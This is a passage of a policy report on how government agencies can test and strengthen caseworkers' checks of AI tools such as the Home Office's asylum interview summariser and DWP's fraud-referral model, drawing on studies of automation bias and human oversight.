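An agency needs two trials to answer both questions about the summary tool, one on live claims and one on closed claims. Only the live trial can show how the tool affects ordinary decisions. But the agency cannot plant errors in the file of someone who is seeking asylum, so it has to plant them in closed files.

In the live trial, the agency can allocate the tool at random fairly easily by switching it on for some people and off for others. HM Treasury advises evaluators to consider a randomised trial first, and describes how to allocate a tool by officer, by day or by individual application. Allocating by application gives the fairest comparison of claims, but caseworkers may find the constant switching confusing. Alternating by week is a reasonable compromise, and should continue for several months because caseworkers' habits change. In Los Angeles,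 caseworkers' use of a benefits chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, according to the Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*.

An agency can still include an unassisted group when thousands of people are waiting, because it has to decide those claims anyway and loses only the time the tool would have saved. At 23 minutes saved per claim, that is 345 hours for 900 claims.

Marking costs much more. If each case takes 90 minutes, 1,800 cases take 2,700 hours. Careless marking would save time on each case, but the trial would need more cases. If markers passed 20% of unsound decisions and failed 10% of sound ones, a true fall of five percentage points would appear as 3.5 points, and the trial would need about 2,200 cases per group instead of 900. Markers should see the transcript and the decision, but not the summary or anything else that reveals who had the tool.

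Markers should also finish before the agency sends out its decisions, even if this delays some claimants by a few days, so that caseworkers can correct any mistakes. *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021*, by Britain's immigration inspectorate (ICIBI), found that the Home Office often completed its ordinary quality checks, called Calibre assessments, after it had sent the decision.

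In the trial on closed claims, each caseworker handles some claims with no summary, some with an accurate summary and some with a summary containing a planted fault. The claims without a summary are needed to measure how often caseworkers miss facts unaided. If 40% of caseworkers miss the police visit when the summary omits it, but 10% miss it when they have no summary, the faulty summary accounts for only 30 of the 40 percentage points.

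*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design with 125 American caseworkers who help people apply for food stamps. A control group of 31 answered questions alone, while the others saw prepared chatbot suggestions, some deliberately wrong. Caseworkers did worse with a wrong suggestion than with none. Preparing the suggestions also let the researchers vary the chatbot's accuracy from 53% to 100%, so the results won't go out of date as soon as a better model appears. But the caseworkers answered multiple-choice questions in well under a minute each, which is very different from finding an omission in a long transcript, so an asylum trial should use whole files.

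Suppose 20 caseworkers each handle 30 closed claims: ten without a summary, 15 with an accurate one and five with a faulty one. That gives 100 chances to catch a fault. If caseworkers catch 60 of them, the estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points, or somewhat more because each caseworker is tested on several faults. A quarter of the summaries would be faulty, which may make caseworkers unusually suspicious. At the pilot's rate of 9%, the agency would need about 1,100 summaries to get 100 faults. Caseworkers should know that some summaries may be wrong, but knowing this will make them more alert. The measured catch rate is therefore probably higher than the agency can expect in daily work.

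The trial also needs realistic time limits. Civil Service World's *NAO report highlights asylum system failings* says the National Audit Office found that faster processing of asylum applications sometimes lowered the quality of decisions. A caseworker with a free afternoon may check every line of a summary that she would only skim on a day with three decisions due. The agency could take normal time limits from its records and use a tighter limit for half the claims, to see what would happen if managers raised targets. Splitting the claims halves the number behind each estimate, but rushed work won't harm claimants because their claims are already closed.

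Trials should include novices because new caseworkers may gain most from a tool and also be least able to spot its mistakes. Including them raises the cost, since they work slowly and need supervision. Comparing them with experts raises it further, because detecting a five-point difference between the tool's effects on the two groups takes about four times as many cases as detecting a five-point effect overall. An agency that can't afford that many cases should at least report the two groups separately, and shouldn't assume that a result from experts applies to new recruits.

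The illustrative costs for the summary tool are based on a caseworker taking three hours on each closed claim. Markers can mark the closed claims quickly because they already know which faults to look for.

| | Live claims | Closed claims |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Does the tool change the share of sound decisions? | Do caseworkers catch faulty summaries? |
| Size | 900 claims with the tool, 900 without | 30 claims for each of 20 caseworkers |
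| Caseworkers' time | 345 hours of savings given up | 1,800 hours |
| Markers' time | 2,700 hours | 150 hours |
| Main weakness | The agency cannot plant faults | Caseworkers know it is a test |

The two trials would take about 5,000 hours, or roughly three years of one person's work. The Home Office had a backlog of 64,426 initial asylum decisions at the end of 2025, according to the Morning Star's *Faster asylum decisions have slashed application backlog but driven surge in appeals*. If each decision involved a separate interview and the tool really saved 23 minutes on each, it would save about 24,700 hours. The trials would use up about a fifth of that, which is a lot, but deciding tens of thousands of claims with a tool that makes decisions worse would be far more harmful.

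A department that can't spare 5,000 hours at once should start with the trial on closed claims, which takes less than half the time and puts no claimant at risk.

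## Whether trained caseworkers catch the tool's mistakes

A trial on closed claims would show how many faulty summaries an agency's own caseworkers catch. Until then, the agency has to rely on studies of other tools and other people, which disagree. One reason they disagree is that "a trained human checks it" assumes five things: the caseworker can see the evidence, knows how the tool fails, has time to check, notices the error and can disagree with the tool without being penalised.

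All five have to be true of the same claim. If each were true of 90% of claims, independently of the others, all five would be true of only 59% (0.9⁵).

### Seeing the evidence

The most encouraging evidence comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county began giving a risk score for most calls to its child welfare hotline workers, who decide whether a family should be investigated. The score runs from 1 to 20 and reflects how likely the children are to be reported again or removed from their home. If the score for removal reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

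The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros by mistake, so some scores were wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with call workers' decisions. The workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label.

Caseworkers did better at catching mistakes when the score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Later outcomes supported their choices, since more than half of the underestimated cases they investigated went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

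These were caseworkers deciding real cases, which is rare in this research. De-Arteaga and colleagues think it mattered that the workers could still hear the call and open the county's records, which held the correct information even when the score did not reflect it. The workers had also learned to decide cases before the score existed.

The study is less reassuring about false flags for benefit fraud, because those are scores that are too high, and workers were more likely to let through the tool's overestimates than its underestimates. They clearly corrected overestimates only in the highest score band, and even there they investigated most of the wrongly labelled cases. Not all of those investigations were mistakes, since a family just below the cut-off might still need a visit.

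Asylum caseworkers can also open the original evidence, but in the pilot the summaries didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from. According to the Home Office, some users said they saved hardly any time for that reason. A caseworker who searches 50 pages to check one sentence can easily use up the 23 minutes that the summary saved. If the summary leaves out the police visit, the caseworker has no sentence about it to check against the transcript.

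Access to the evidence doesn't help caseworkers catch a mistake if the evidence is wrong too. In the Avola scenario, the caseworker and the software rely on the same outdated records, so looking at them again would only confirm the mistake. Allegheny's workers, by contrast, had a second source of information that the fault had not affected.

### Noticing the error

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 people saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some believed that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. The first group was no more likely to follow the prediction than the second, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

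The second experiment, with 904 people, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background, and participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this selective adherence.

The third experiment used 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might also differ from the public for other reasons. The participants judged imaginary teachers, so the experiment did not test them on their own casework.

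These results are easy to over-read because the experiments compared people's reliance on an algorithm's advice with their reliance on a human's, and people can rely too much on both. An asylum caseworker who trusts a tool's faulty summary as much as she would trust a colleague's has no automation bias by this measure, but her trust in it can still harm the claimant.

Selective adherence is probably the greater danger in asylum work, where caseworkers often have to judge whether a claimant is telling the truth. Dutch researchers led by Friso Selten found that officials put more trust in AI recommendations that confirm what they already think. In the earlier example, the summary turned "I think it was March 2023" into 3 March. A caseworker who already doubts the claimant may take the conflict with another date as proof that she is lying, while a colleague who believes her may check the transcript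 and find the mistake.

The evidence from benefits casework is less reassuring than the Dutch experiments. When Gosciak and colleagues tested food stamp caseworkers, wrong chatbot suggestions misled them, and the test was closer to daily casework than the Dutch task of rating teachers.

### Knowing about a fault and following it anyway

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre of whether a warning is enough. The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, so none took part as a public caseworker. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend money to. The applicants were real people who had already done a paid task, and participants earned more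 if they picked someone who had done it well.

About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third saw advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw advice from a "generic" AI that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this group that the AI used gender and nationality and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

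Participants followed the two AIs' recommendations equally often, choosing the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the recommendation was clear. But the advice still changed the outcome. People deciding alone favoured women, whereas people using the generic AI discriminated against them. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The override rate is the share of outputs that caseworkers reject, and a high rate isn't necessarily evidence of good oversight. The participants rejected a lot of advice, but not the discriminatory advice. Some rejected fair advice because of their own preferences about whom to choose.

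A 2025 hiring experiment at the University of Washington had a similar result. According to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five were equally qualified. When a simulated AI favoured candidates of one race, participants tended to do the same. Recruiters and caseworkers have different duties, so these experiments can't be used to estimate how often caseworkers catch a tool's mistakes in asylum or benefit claims, but they do show that an agency can't assume a warning works.

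### Time, and permission to disagree

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into groups that affected the help they could get. The software was supposed to advise clerks, who could change its result. Early figures suggest that clerks changed the result in just under one case in 100, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Most lacked the time to consider the decision in detail and feared trouble from supervisors.

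The low override rate doesn't prove on its own that clerks were failing to catch mistakes, because it doesn't show how often the software was wrong. If the software was wrong about 1% of people, clerks might have corrected nearly every mistake, but if it was wrong about 10%, they corrected at most one mistake in ten. The clerks' reasons for agreeing with the software are stronger evidence of failure, because neither has anything to do with whether it was right.

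Austria's employment service developed a similar tool and also left the final classification to its staff. In both countries jobseekers had no right to question or appeal the profile, which made the staff member's check more important.

Allegheny's call workers rejected 34% of mandatory labels, although each rejection needed a supervisor's approval. The county investigated about 45% of calls before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as it could. Rejecting a label therefore saved the county some work. Polish clerks had a stronger formal right to disagree, but agreeing was easier because a clerk who changed a profile created work for herself and took a risk.

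Benefit fraud checks may be closer to the Polish case. An employee who approves a flagged advance that turns out to be fraudulent may have to explain it, whereas a wrongly refused claimant may give up. Besides telling staff that they have the final say, an agency should check whether they feel free to disagree with the tool by looking at what happens to those who do, including their workload and appraisals.

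Gaudeul and colleagues held interviews and workshops with 13 of their participants and found that the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer. They put its interests before their own view of fairness, without needing a threat from a supervisor. If an agency's managers talk mostly about clearing the backlog, caseworkers will probably take that as guidance on how much to check.

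### Ben Green's argument

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks policies requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In his 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which Wilson and colleagues quote at length, Green argues that these policies assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, although the evidence suggests they often can't. The requirement therefore gives little protection, but it makes a flawed tool look acceptable. It also lets agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result", because they can blame the person who was supposed to catch the mistake.

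The argument fits several cases here. The Home Office answers questions about faulty summaries by pointing to its "human in the loop", and DWP calls human review the "ultimate safeguard" for its Advances model. Neither has published what share of mistakes its reviewers catch. If a summary omits a police visit and this leads to a wrongful refusal, the blame is most likely to fall on the caseworker who was told to read everything, even if her targets left no time for it.

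Human oversight sometimes works. Allegheny's call workers corrected some wrong scores that full automation would have left in place. Green's argument allows for this, because it doesn't require that humans never help. The call workers had full records, experience from before the tool was introduced and an incentive to question it. An agency can't expect the same result unless it offers similar conditions.

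Others accept Green's evidence but draw a different conclusion. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* says human oversight can work but often fails, so the law should require providers and agencies to test it. Green's own solution is fairly similar. He wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence for the kind of oversight they propose, before the public reviews the plan.

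The main disagreement is over who has the burden of proof on human oversight. Under most current rules, an agency can name a human overseer and leave critics to show that the arrangement fails. Green would require the agency to show that it works. His case is stronger because only the agency can plant faults in closed files or time its staff. A tool may still be worth using if caseworkers catch few of its mistakes, but the agency must then justify it by the tool's own error rate and stop counting the caseworker as a safeguard.

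### What public servants know about AI

Technical literacy means knowing enough about how a tool works and fails to judge when its output needs checking. Surveys of public servants mostly measure other things, such as whether they use AI and trust it. In a British survey published in 2024 by Jonathan Bright and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute, 22% of 938 public service professionals were using generative AI. While 61% trusted its output, only 32% thought their workplace had clear guidance on using it. The respondents worked in services such as health and education, and staff in a benefits office might answer differently.

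Lyu and colleagues cite a later survey in which 95% of British councils said they were using or exploring generative AI. Their interviewees named an unprepared workforce as one of the main obstacles to using it responsibly. Together these studies suggest that use has spread faster than training, but none tests whether a public servant can find a mistake in a summary.

Asking caseworkers how confident they are is a poor substitute for that test. In the Home Office's survey of people who used the summary tool, 23% (about six of the 26 who replied) were not fully confident in its summaries. Overseers need some doubt, although Alsherif and Deen present this figure as a weakness of the tool. The majority were probably right to be confident during the pilot, because specialists had already removed the faulty summaries, but that confidence would be misplaced now that specialists check only a tiny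 fraction of summaries.

More knowledge of AI doesn't always make people more careful. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an identification task set in a national security context, in which they could take advice from an AI or a human. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most.

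This pattern is awkward for an agency because a short introductory course is most likely to turn people who know nothing about AI into people who know a little. However, Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow the same people through a course. People who have picked up some knowledge of AI may simply be the ones who like it. The study is a reason to test introductory training before relying on it, but it does not prove that such training backfires.

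Newer work on chatbots shows a similar problem with self-assessment. Daniela Fernandes and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. They scored about three points higher than people normally do without it, but overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those who knew more about AI were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. That link is also a correlation, and the participants weren't caseworkers. But it suggests that an agency shouldn't ask staff to rate their own ability to check a tool, because the most confident staff may be misjudging their ability.

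### Knowing the tool and knowing the casework

A caseworker needs to understand both the tool and asylum work to catch a mistake, but courses on AI teach only about the tool. They teach her that a fluent summary can leave things out, but she also has to know that a second police visit changes the claim.

| Mistake | What casework knowledge adds | What knowledge of the tool adds |
|---|---|---|
| The summary omits the police's return in April | A second visit suggests that the police are still interested in her | A summary can omit a fact without leaving any sign |
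| The policy answer drops the condition about relatives | Support from relatives often decides whether a woman can move safely | The tool may have used the wrong passage, so the full note needs checking |
| The drafted questions ignore unsafe staffing | Unsafe conditions can be a good reason to quit | A complete-looking list may still miss the topic that matters |
| The referral model flags a genuine request | Which documents would settle the doubt | Many flagged requests are genuine, so a flag is weak evidence |

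Knowledge of casework is probably more important than knowledge of how the tool works. Allegheny's call workers did not know about the software fault and had no explanation of the tool's scores, but they still resisted some of the wrong ones because they could assess a family themselves. An expert on language models who had never decided an asylum claim could not check a summary of one in the same way.

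A review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI, which Wilson and colleagues summarise, also supports this view. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the stronger of the two when that was the person, and worse when it was the AI. This is probably because people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore advice, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

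The review also found losses in tasks that involved making a decision and gains in tasks that involved creating something. This could favour a tool that drafts questions over one that scores claims, although Colorado's adjudicators did not write measurably better questions with their drafting tool. The review's comparison is also strict, because a caseworker with a tool can do worse than the tool alone and still do better than she would have done without it.

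New recruits are the hardest problem, because they have not yet developed the judgement to question a tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started after the score was introduced would resist its errors as well as longer-serving colleagues did. An asylum caseworker who has used summaries since her first week may never learn to pick out the material facts in a 50-page transcript. The agency could have recruits decide claims without the tool for their first few months, and should test whether this helps them catch a larger share of errors later.

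### The training that the Home Office and DWP describe

The Home Office has described its training in several answers to MPs. On 13 April 2026 the minister Alex Norris said that everyone in the department had to complete a learning package called "AI for all" in 2025. He said caseworkers had also received "comprehensive training" on the policy search tool, APS, before its launch. In the same answer, published on Parallel Parliament, he confirmed that APS has no standard operating procedure.

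It is hard to see what comprehensive training could teach without an agreed procedure. A caseworker needs to know when a policy answer is good enough to use and when she must read more. The designers intend her to open the full country note, which is a start, but that doesn't tell her what to look for. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment asked for this kind of guidance on when to override an AI. Alsherif and Deen ask for it too, on behalf of asylum claimants, and object that the minister gave no detail of the AI training package's content, length or assessment.

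The summary tool, ACS, is a bigger concern. Norris repeated the claim about APS training on 17 and 28 April, but neither answer mentions any training on ACS. Norris also wrote in the second that ACS "has not yet been operationalised", but according to another answer published the same day, it went live on 27 April. The conflict may only reflect slow drafting. But an agency should be able to say on any given date whether a tool is in use and whether its users have learned how it fails.

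The Home Office may still have trained caseworkers on ACS without mentioning it. Open Rights Group says that ministers' answers and letters, together with freedom of information responses, give "conflicting accounts of the training given to caseworkers", and that the Home Office refused to release information about staff training. If the training is good, publishing the slides and test results would be an easy way to answer the criticism, but publishing only the number of people who completed it would not be enough.

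The "AI for all" course is unlikely to have taught anyone to notice when an ACS summary leaves out a police visit. Every member of the department took it, including people who never decide claims, and they took it before ACS reached most caseworkers. It may still be sensible as a general course, since staff should know not to paste case notes into a public chatbot.

DWP entered "N/A" under required training in its public record for the Universal Credit Advances model. The reason may be policy rather than negligence. DWP decided not to tell employees that a model sent them the case, and a course on the model would reveal this. Hiding the model is probably a more dependable safeguard than warning employees about it.

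One drawback is that an employee who doesn't know the model exists can correct its effect on one claimant but can't notice that the model keeps sending her genuine requests from older people. Since nobody on the front line checks the model, DWP's analysts have to, which makes the gaps in their published fairness figures more serious.

The employees still need training in the casework, and "N/A" doesn't mean they get none. DWP could teach them which documents settle common doubts, and that a referral for review is not evidence of fraud. The second lesson would not reveal the model, because DWP already mixes control cases with the high-risk ones.

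### Training with evidence behind it

Explaining the tool seems to do little on its own. The Parliament Magazine article describes an experiment by its authors in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even though they received an explanation of how it worked and used it for several rounds. The Joint Research Centre's participants knew which characteristics the discriminatory AI took into account and were influenced by it anyway.

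Practice on real mistakes has better support, though the evidence is old and limited. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who saw wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid's advice more thoroughly than those who had only been warned that it could fail. The training reduced the risk of following bad advice but did not remove it.

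Too much exposure to errors can make caseworkers rely on the tool too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake relied on it less, and other research in which people rejected algorithms that were more accurate than they were. A caseworker who learns to distrust every summary will waste time on good ones. Training should include plenty of sound summaries, and trainees should get credit for accepting them.

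Two other measures are worth testing. In the Washington hiring experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This recommendation is based on the Joint Research Centre's work, but the experiment itself did not test it. It may still help, because caseworkers rarely find out whether a summary they trusted was wrong, and it is difficult to improve without that feedback.

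A practice session for the asylum tool could start with the trainee reading the transcript of a closed claim, as she would before a decision. A few days later, she would receive the summary and decide whether she can rely on it, with the transcript available and a normal time limit. She would write down anything missing or wrong. The trainer would then show her the list that experts made, with the page where each missing fact appears, and they would discuss why she overlooked any of the problems.

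The delay matters because caseworkers often return to a claim after working on others. The faulty summaries that specialists removed from the Home Office pilot would be enough to start the practice, most of which should be on omissions.

### Testing competence instead of attendance

A completion certificate shows only that a caseworker finished the training. To find out whether she can check the tool's summaries, the agency has to test her on summaries she has not seen before. It needs to measure both the share of faulty summaries she catches and the share of sound ones she wrongly rejects, because a caseworker who rejected every summary would catch every faulty one.

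Short tests are unreliable. Suppose the agency wants caseworkers who catch 80% of faulty summaries, and its test includes eight faulty summaries, of which a caseworker must catch at least six to pass. A caseworker who normally catches half will pass about 14% of the time, and one who normally catches 80% will fail about 20% of the time. With 20 faulty summaries and a pass mark of 14, those figures fall to about 6% and 9%.

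Checking 20 faulty summaries and 20 sound ones would take about 48 hours at 72 minutes per transcript. The agency could spread the test over a year or use extracts of a few pages, although a missing fact is easier to find in an extract. It might give the full test only to people who check summaries every day and a shorter one to everyone else, without treating a single result from the shorter test as proof of anything.

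The agency should also test the course. It rarely has room to train everyone in the same week, so it can choose at random who goes first and test both groups before the second group starts. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60%, it would need about 94 faulty summaries in each group by the formula used for the trials. If each caseworker gets ten faulty summaries and a tenth of the variation comes from differences between caseworkers, it would need about 180 summaries per group. That is 18 caseworkers per group, a small number for a department that is about to train everyone.

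A test under exam conditions will probably overstate how well caseworkers catch mistakes, so the agency should use it mainly to find people who need more practice and faults that almost everyone misses. It should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model. If most of a unit fails after good training, the agency should stop blaming individuals and accept that the human check does not work for this tool as claimed in the assurance case.

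## Arranging casework so that the tool can be checked

A unit that fails its competence test still has claims to decide. Besides retraining people, the agency can change the work so that a claimant's safety depends less on what each caseworker knows about AI. Any extra checking has to fit into the little time the tool saves.

### What a full check costs

The Home Office pilot's figures imply that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one, a saving of 23. If a caseworker rereads the whole transcript to check the summary, she spends about 72 minutes on the transcript plus the time she spent on the summary, so the tool slows her down.

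If a 72-minute review covers 50 pages, the 23 minutes saved per claim are enough to review only 16. A useful check therefore has to be short. A ten-minute check leaves a saving of 13 minutes per claim, or about 2,170 hours over 10,000 claims.

These numbers are relevant to the dispute between Alsherif and Deen and the Home Office. Alsherif and Deen object that caseworkers have no duty to verify a summary against the transcript, while the Home Office points to their duty to read everything. The department's quality checkers also ask whether caseworkers considered every document submitted in support of the claim, according to a minister's reply on Parallel Parliament. In October 2026 the department said that the AI tools only "assist in navigating interview records and policy information", in a statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe,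 WIRED Reports* (2026).

Illingworth objects that the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript. This is a little too strong, because the tool may help a caseworker who has already read the transcript find the right passage faster. Many caseworkers also heard the evidence themselves. In a survey for *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by Britain's chief immigration inspector, 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, in which the person who interviews a claimant also decides the claim.

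Caseworkers were leaving at a rate of 42% a year, typically after about 11 months, so colleagues must take over some of their claims. A caseworker who takes over a claim may read the summary before any other account of the interview. The quality checks cover whether she considered the transcript, but Illingworth reports that they exclude the summary, so she could pass them even if nobody had compared the summary with the transcript.

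Ordering caseworkers to compare every line would not help much. If managers still expected a review to take 49 minutes, caseworkers would tick the box without doing the comparison, and if managers allowed enough time, the tool would no longer save time.

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked 12 experienced graders to oversee an AI that had marked students' tests. The graders had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Most began by regrading every answer and comparing their marks with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating. Afterwards they preferred to concentrate on answers where a mistake was likely or would do the most harm, such as making a student fail. The researchers studied how the graders approached and experienced the work, not how many errors they caught, and none of the graders was a caseworker.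 But the study suggests that people need a narrower instruction than "oversee the AI".

### Quicker ways to check a summary

Linking each sentence of the summary to the passage it came from can speed up checking. The designers left source references out of the pilot to make the tool less complex, and the Home Office said it could revisit this. Only 42% of survey respondents thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. If a summary has 20 sentences and each link takes 20 seconds to follow, a caseworker can check them all in about seven minutes. She would find that "I think it was March" had become 3 March, and that the remark about the security service was the neighbour's guess.

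Links don't show what a summary leaves out, so developers could also shade the parts of the transcript that the summary drew on. The police visit on page 31 would then be unshaded. But if the summary drew on 30 of 50 pages, reading the other 20 at the usual pace would take 29 minutes, which is more than the tool saves, so the caseworker would have to skim them.

Another option is to hide the summary until the caseworker has read the transcript. Allegheny's call workers caught some wrong scores because they had their own source of information about the family, and reading the transcript first gives a caseworker a similar source. Software can check that she opened the file, but not that she read it. Her memory will also fade if she reads the transcript in March and decides the claim in April.

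She could therefore spend five minutes after the interview listing the material facts. If she writes down that the police came back in April and took a laptop, and the summary leaves this out, she will see the omission as soon as she compares the two. This probably takes less time than any other way of catching omissions, though an agency should test it first. The five minutes should come out of the time the tool saves rather than from the interview, because 77% of the caseworkers in Tuckett's survey disagreed that the two-hour target for interviews was long enough to explore a claim thoroughly.

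Caseworkers could also record a provisional decision before they see the tool's output. In a 2021 experiment on choosing ingredients for meals, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tried three ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's suggestion, including having them answer first. People relied less on wrong suggestions than when they only saw the AI's explanations, but they disliked the most effective designs. In asylum work, a provisional decision could make selective adherence worse, because a caseworker who has already written "not credible" may treat every discrepancy in the summary as confirmation. Writing a list of facts doesn't commit her to a view in the same way.

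### Hiding the score and the reason

An agency can hide a risk score from the employees who review a case, as DWP does with flagged advances. An employee who saw that a request had scored 92 out of 100 might read an odd detail about rent as evidence of fraud, but without the score she has to judge the detail itself. The agency can't hide a summary in the same way, because the employee is supposed to use it.

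The control referrals that DWP mixes in also help disguise why a request is in the queue. How well this works depends on the proportion of controls, which isn't in the department's public record. If only five of every 100 requests are controls, employees will soon work out that nearly every request is there because something looked suspicious. With 30 controls, they could infer less from a request's presence in the queue, but DWP would be delaying many more people whom the model had rated low risk.

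Hiding the reason for a referral means the employee doesn't know what to look for. If an unusual address triggered the flag, she might check identity documents instead and ask the claimant for papers that don't matter. A standard checklist for every request would give her some direction without indicating how suspicious the request was. DWP could test whether giving the reason helps or harms by showing it to half the reviewers of a set of closed requests and comparing how many genuine requests each half refused.

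### Written reasons for agreeing

Accepting a tool's output is less work than rejecting it if caseworkers have to explain only their rejections, as a participant in the Avola study feared. An agency can remove this incentive to accept by asking for one sentence of explanation either way. The caseworker could cite the transcript page that supports the most important fact in an asylum decision, or the document that settled the doubt about a flagged advance. At two minutes per claim, this would take about 333 hours for 10,000 claims.

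Caseworkers asked to write down their reasoning may paste in the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot to write it. Tuckett found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. A page number is more useful than a paragraph of reasoning because a quality checker can look it up in a minute.

Two groups in the study by Faas and colleagues wanted a screen with no accept or reject decision for each answer, so that they would not slip back into grading. That makes sense for someone who oversees a large batch of marks. But a caseworker is responsible for each decision, so she should have to state what she relied on.

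### What a second reader adds

Suppose a tool summarises 1,000 interviews, 5% of the summaries contain a serious error, and caseworkers catch 40% of those. They catch 20 of the 50 faulty summaries and miss the other 30. How many of those 30 a second reader would catch depends mostly on what she reads.

| Second reader | Faulty summaries caught | Faulty summaries that pass through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 |
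| Reads the same summary and misses the same kinds of error | About 4 | About 26 |
| Catches 40%, independently of the first reader | 12 | 18 |
| Reads the transcript first and catches 70% | 21 | 9 |

Multiplying the two miss rates (0.6 × 0.6) gives an estimate of 18 faulty summaries left after a second reader as good as the first. That estimate is right only if the errors the first reader missed are no harder to catch than the rest. Two people who read the same summary usually find the same errors hard to catch.

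Suppose 20 of the 50 errors are inventions that clash with the rest of the file, and each reader catches 90% of them. The other 30 are omissions, and each reader catches one in 15. The first reader catches 18 inventions and two omissions, or 40% of all the errors. That leaves two inventions and 28 omissions for the second reader, who catches about four of them, rather than the 12 she would catch at a 40% rate. She may do worse if she knows that a colleague has already approved the case. A reader who starts with the transcript can find the police visit on page 31 whether or not the summary mentions it, so she should be much more likely to catch an omission. The 70% in the table is a guess.

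Reading 1,000 transcripts in full a second time would take 1,200 hours, at 72 minutes each, but the tool saves only about 383 hours. That is enough time for a second reading of about a third of claims. Refusals should come first, because a wrong refusal can send someone back to danger.

The Home Office already reviews some refusals after the claimant has appealed. The unit that does this withdrew some of them in 2024, and 74% of those withdrawals were because the decision was wrong or partly flawed, according to Tuckett. Reviewers evidently find mistakes, and it would be better to find them before the claimant receives the refusal.

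Checking only refusals would miss mistakes in the claimant's favour. In 2025 the department's casework experts sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence. The second readers need supervision too. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the specialists who assess decisions, but some units weren't doing these checks. In the units that were, only 38% of the results for decisions were satisfactory.

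The 5% error rate may be too low. After the rollout, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries and failed 22%, according to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*. In a second review of 56 summaries, they failed 30, or about 15% of the original 203. It is unclear exactly what counted as a failure. But if 15% of summaries had a serious error and caseworkers caught 40% of those, they would miss serious errors in 90 of every 1,000 summaries instead of 30.

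### Planted errors in daily work

People find it hard to stay alert for rare errors. If 5% of summaries contain a serious error, a caseworker who reads five a week will come across one about once a month. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Rarity could well cause the same problem in casework, although noticing a missing fact is different from finding an object in a picture.

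Airports test their screeners with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags, and the screener finds out straight away that it was a test. This is safe because the fake weapon exists only in the picture. A false sentence planted in a live asylum summary could end up in the decision, so the agency should plant errors in the summaries of closed claims and add those claims to the caseworker's queue. One a month, at 49 minutes each, would take a caseworker about ten hours a year.

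Surprise tests won't work where caseworkers normally decide the claims of people they have interviewed, because they will realise that a stranger's file is a test. Their agency could run short exercises openly, which would still give them feedback but would probably do less to keep them alert on an ordinary day. Surprise tests suit benefit checks better, because a DWP employee is unlikely to know the claimant, but the test cases would have to be ones the employee could decide without contacting the claimant.

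Staff also need to trust that managers won't use the results against them. The inspectors found that 311 asylum caseworkers were on performance management plans and trust between junior and senior staff was generally low. Caseworkers in that position would probably see planted errors as traps. The agency could give each caseworker their results privately and send managers only the totals.

### Protected time and authority to override

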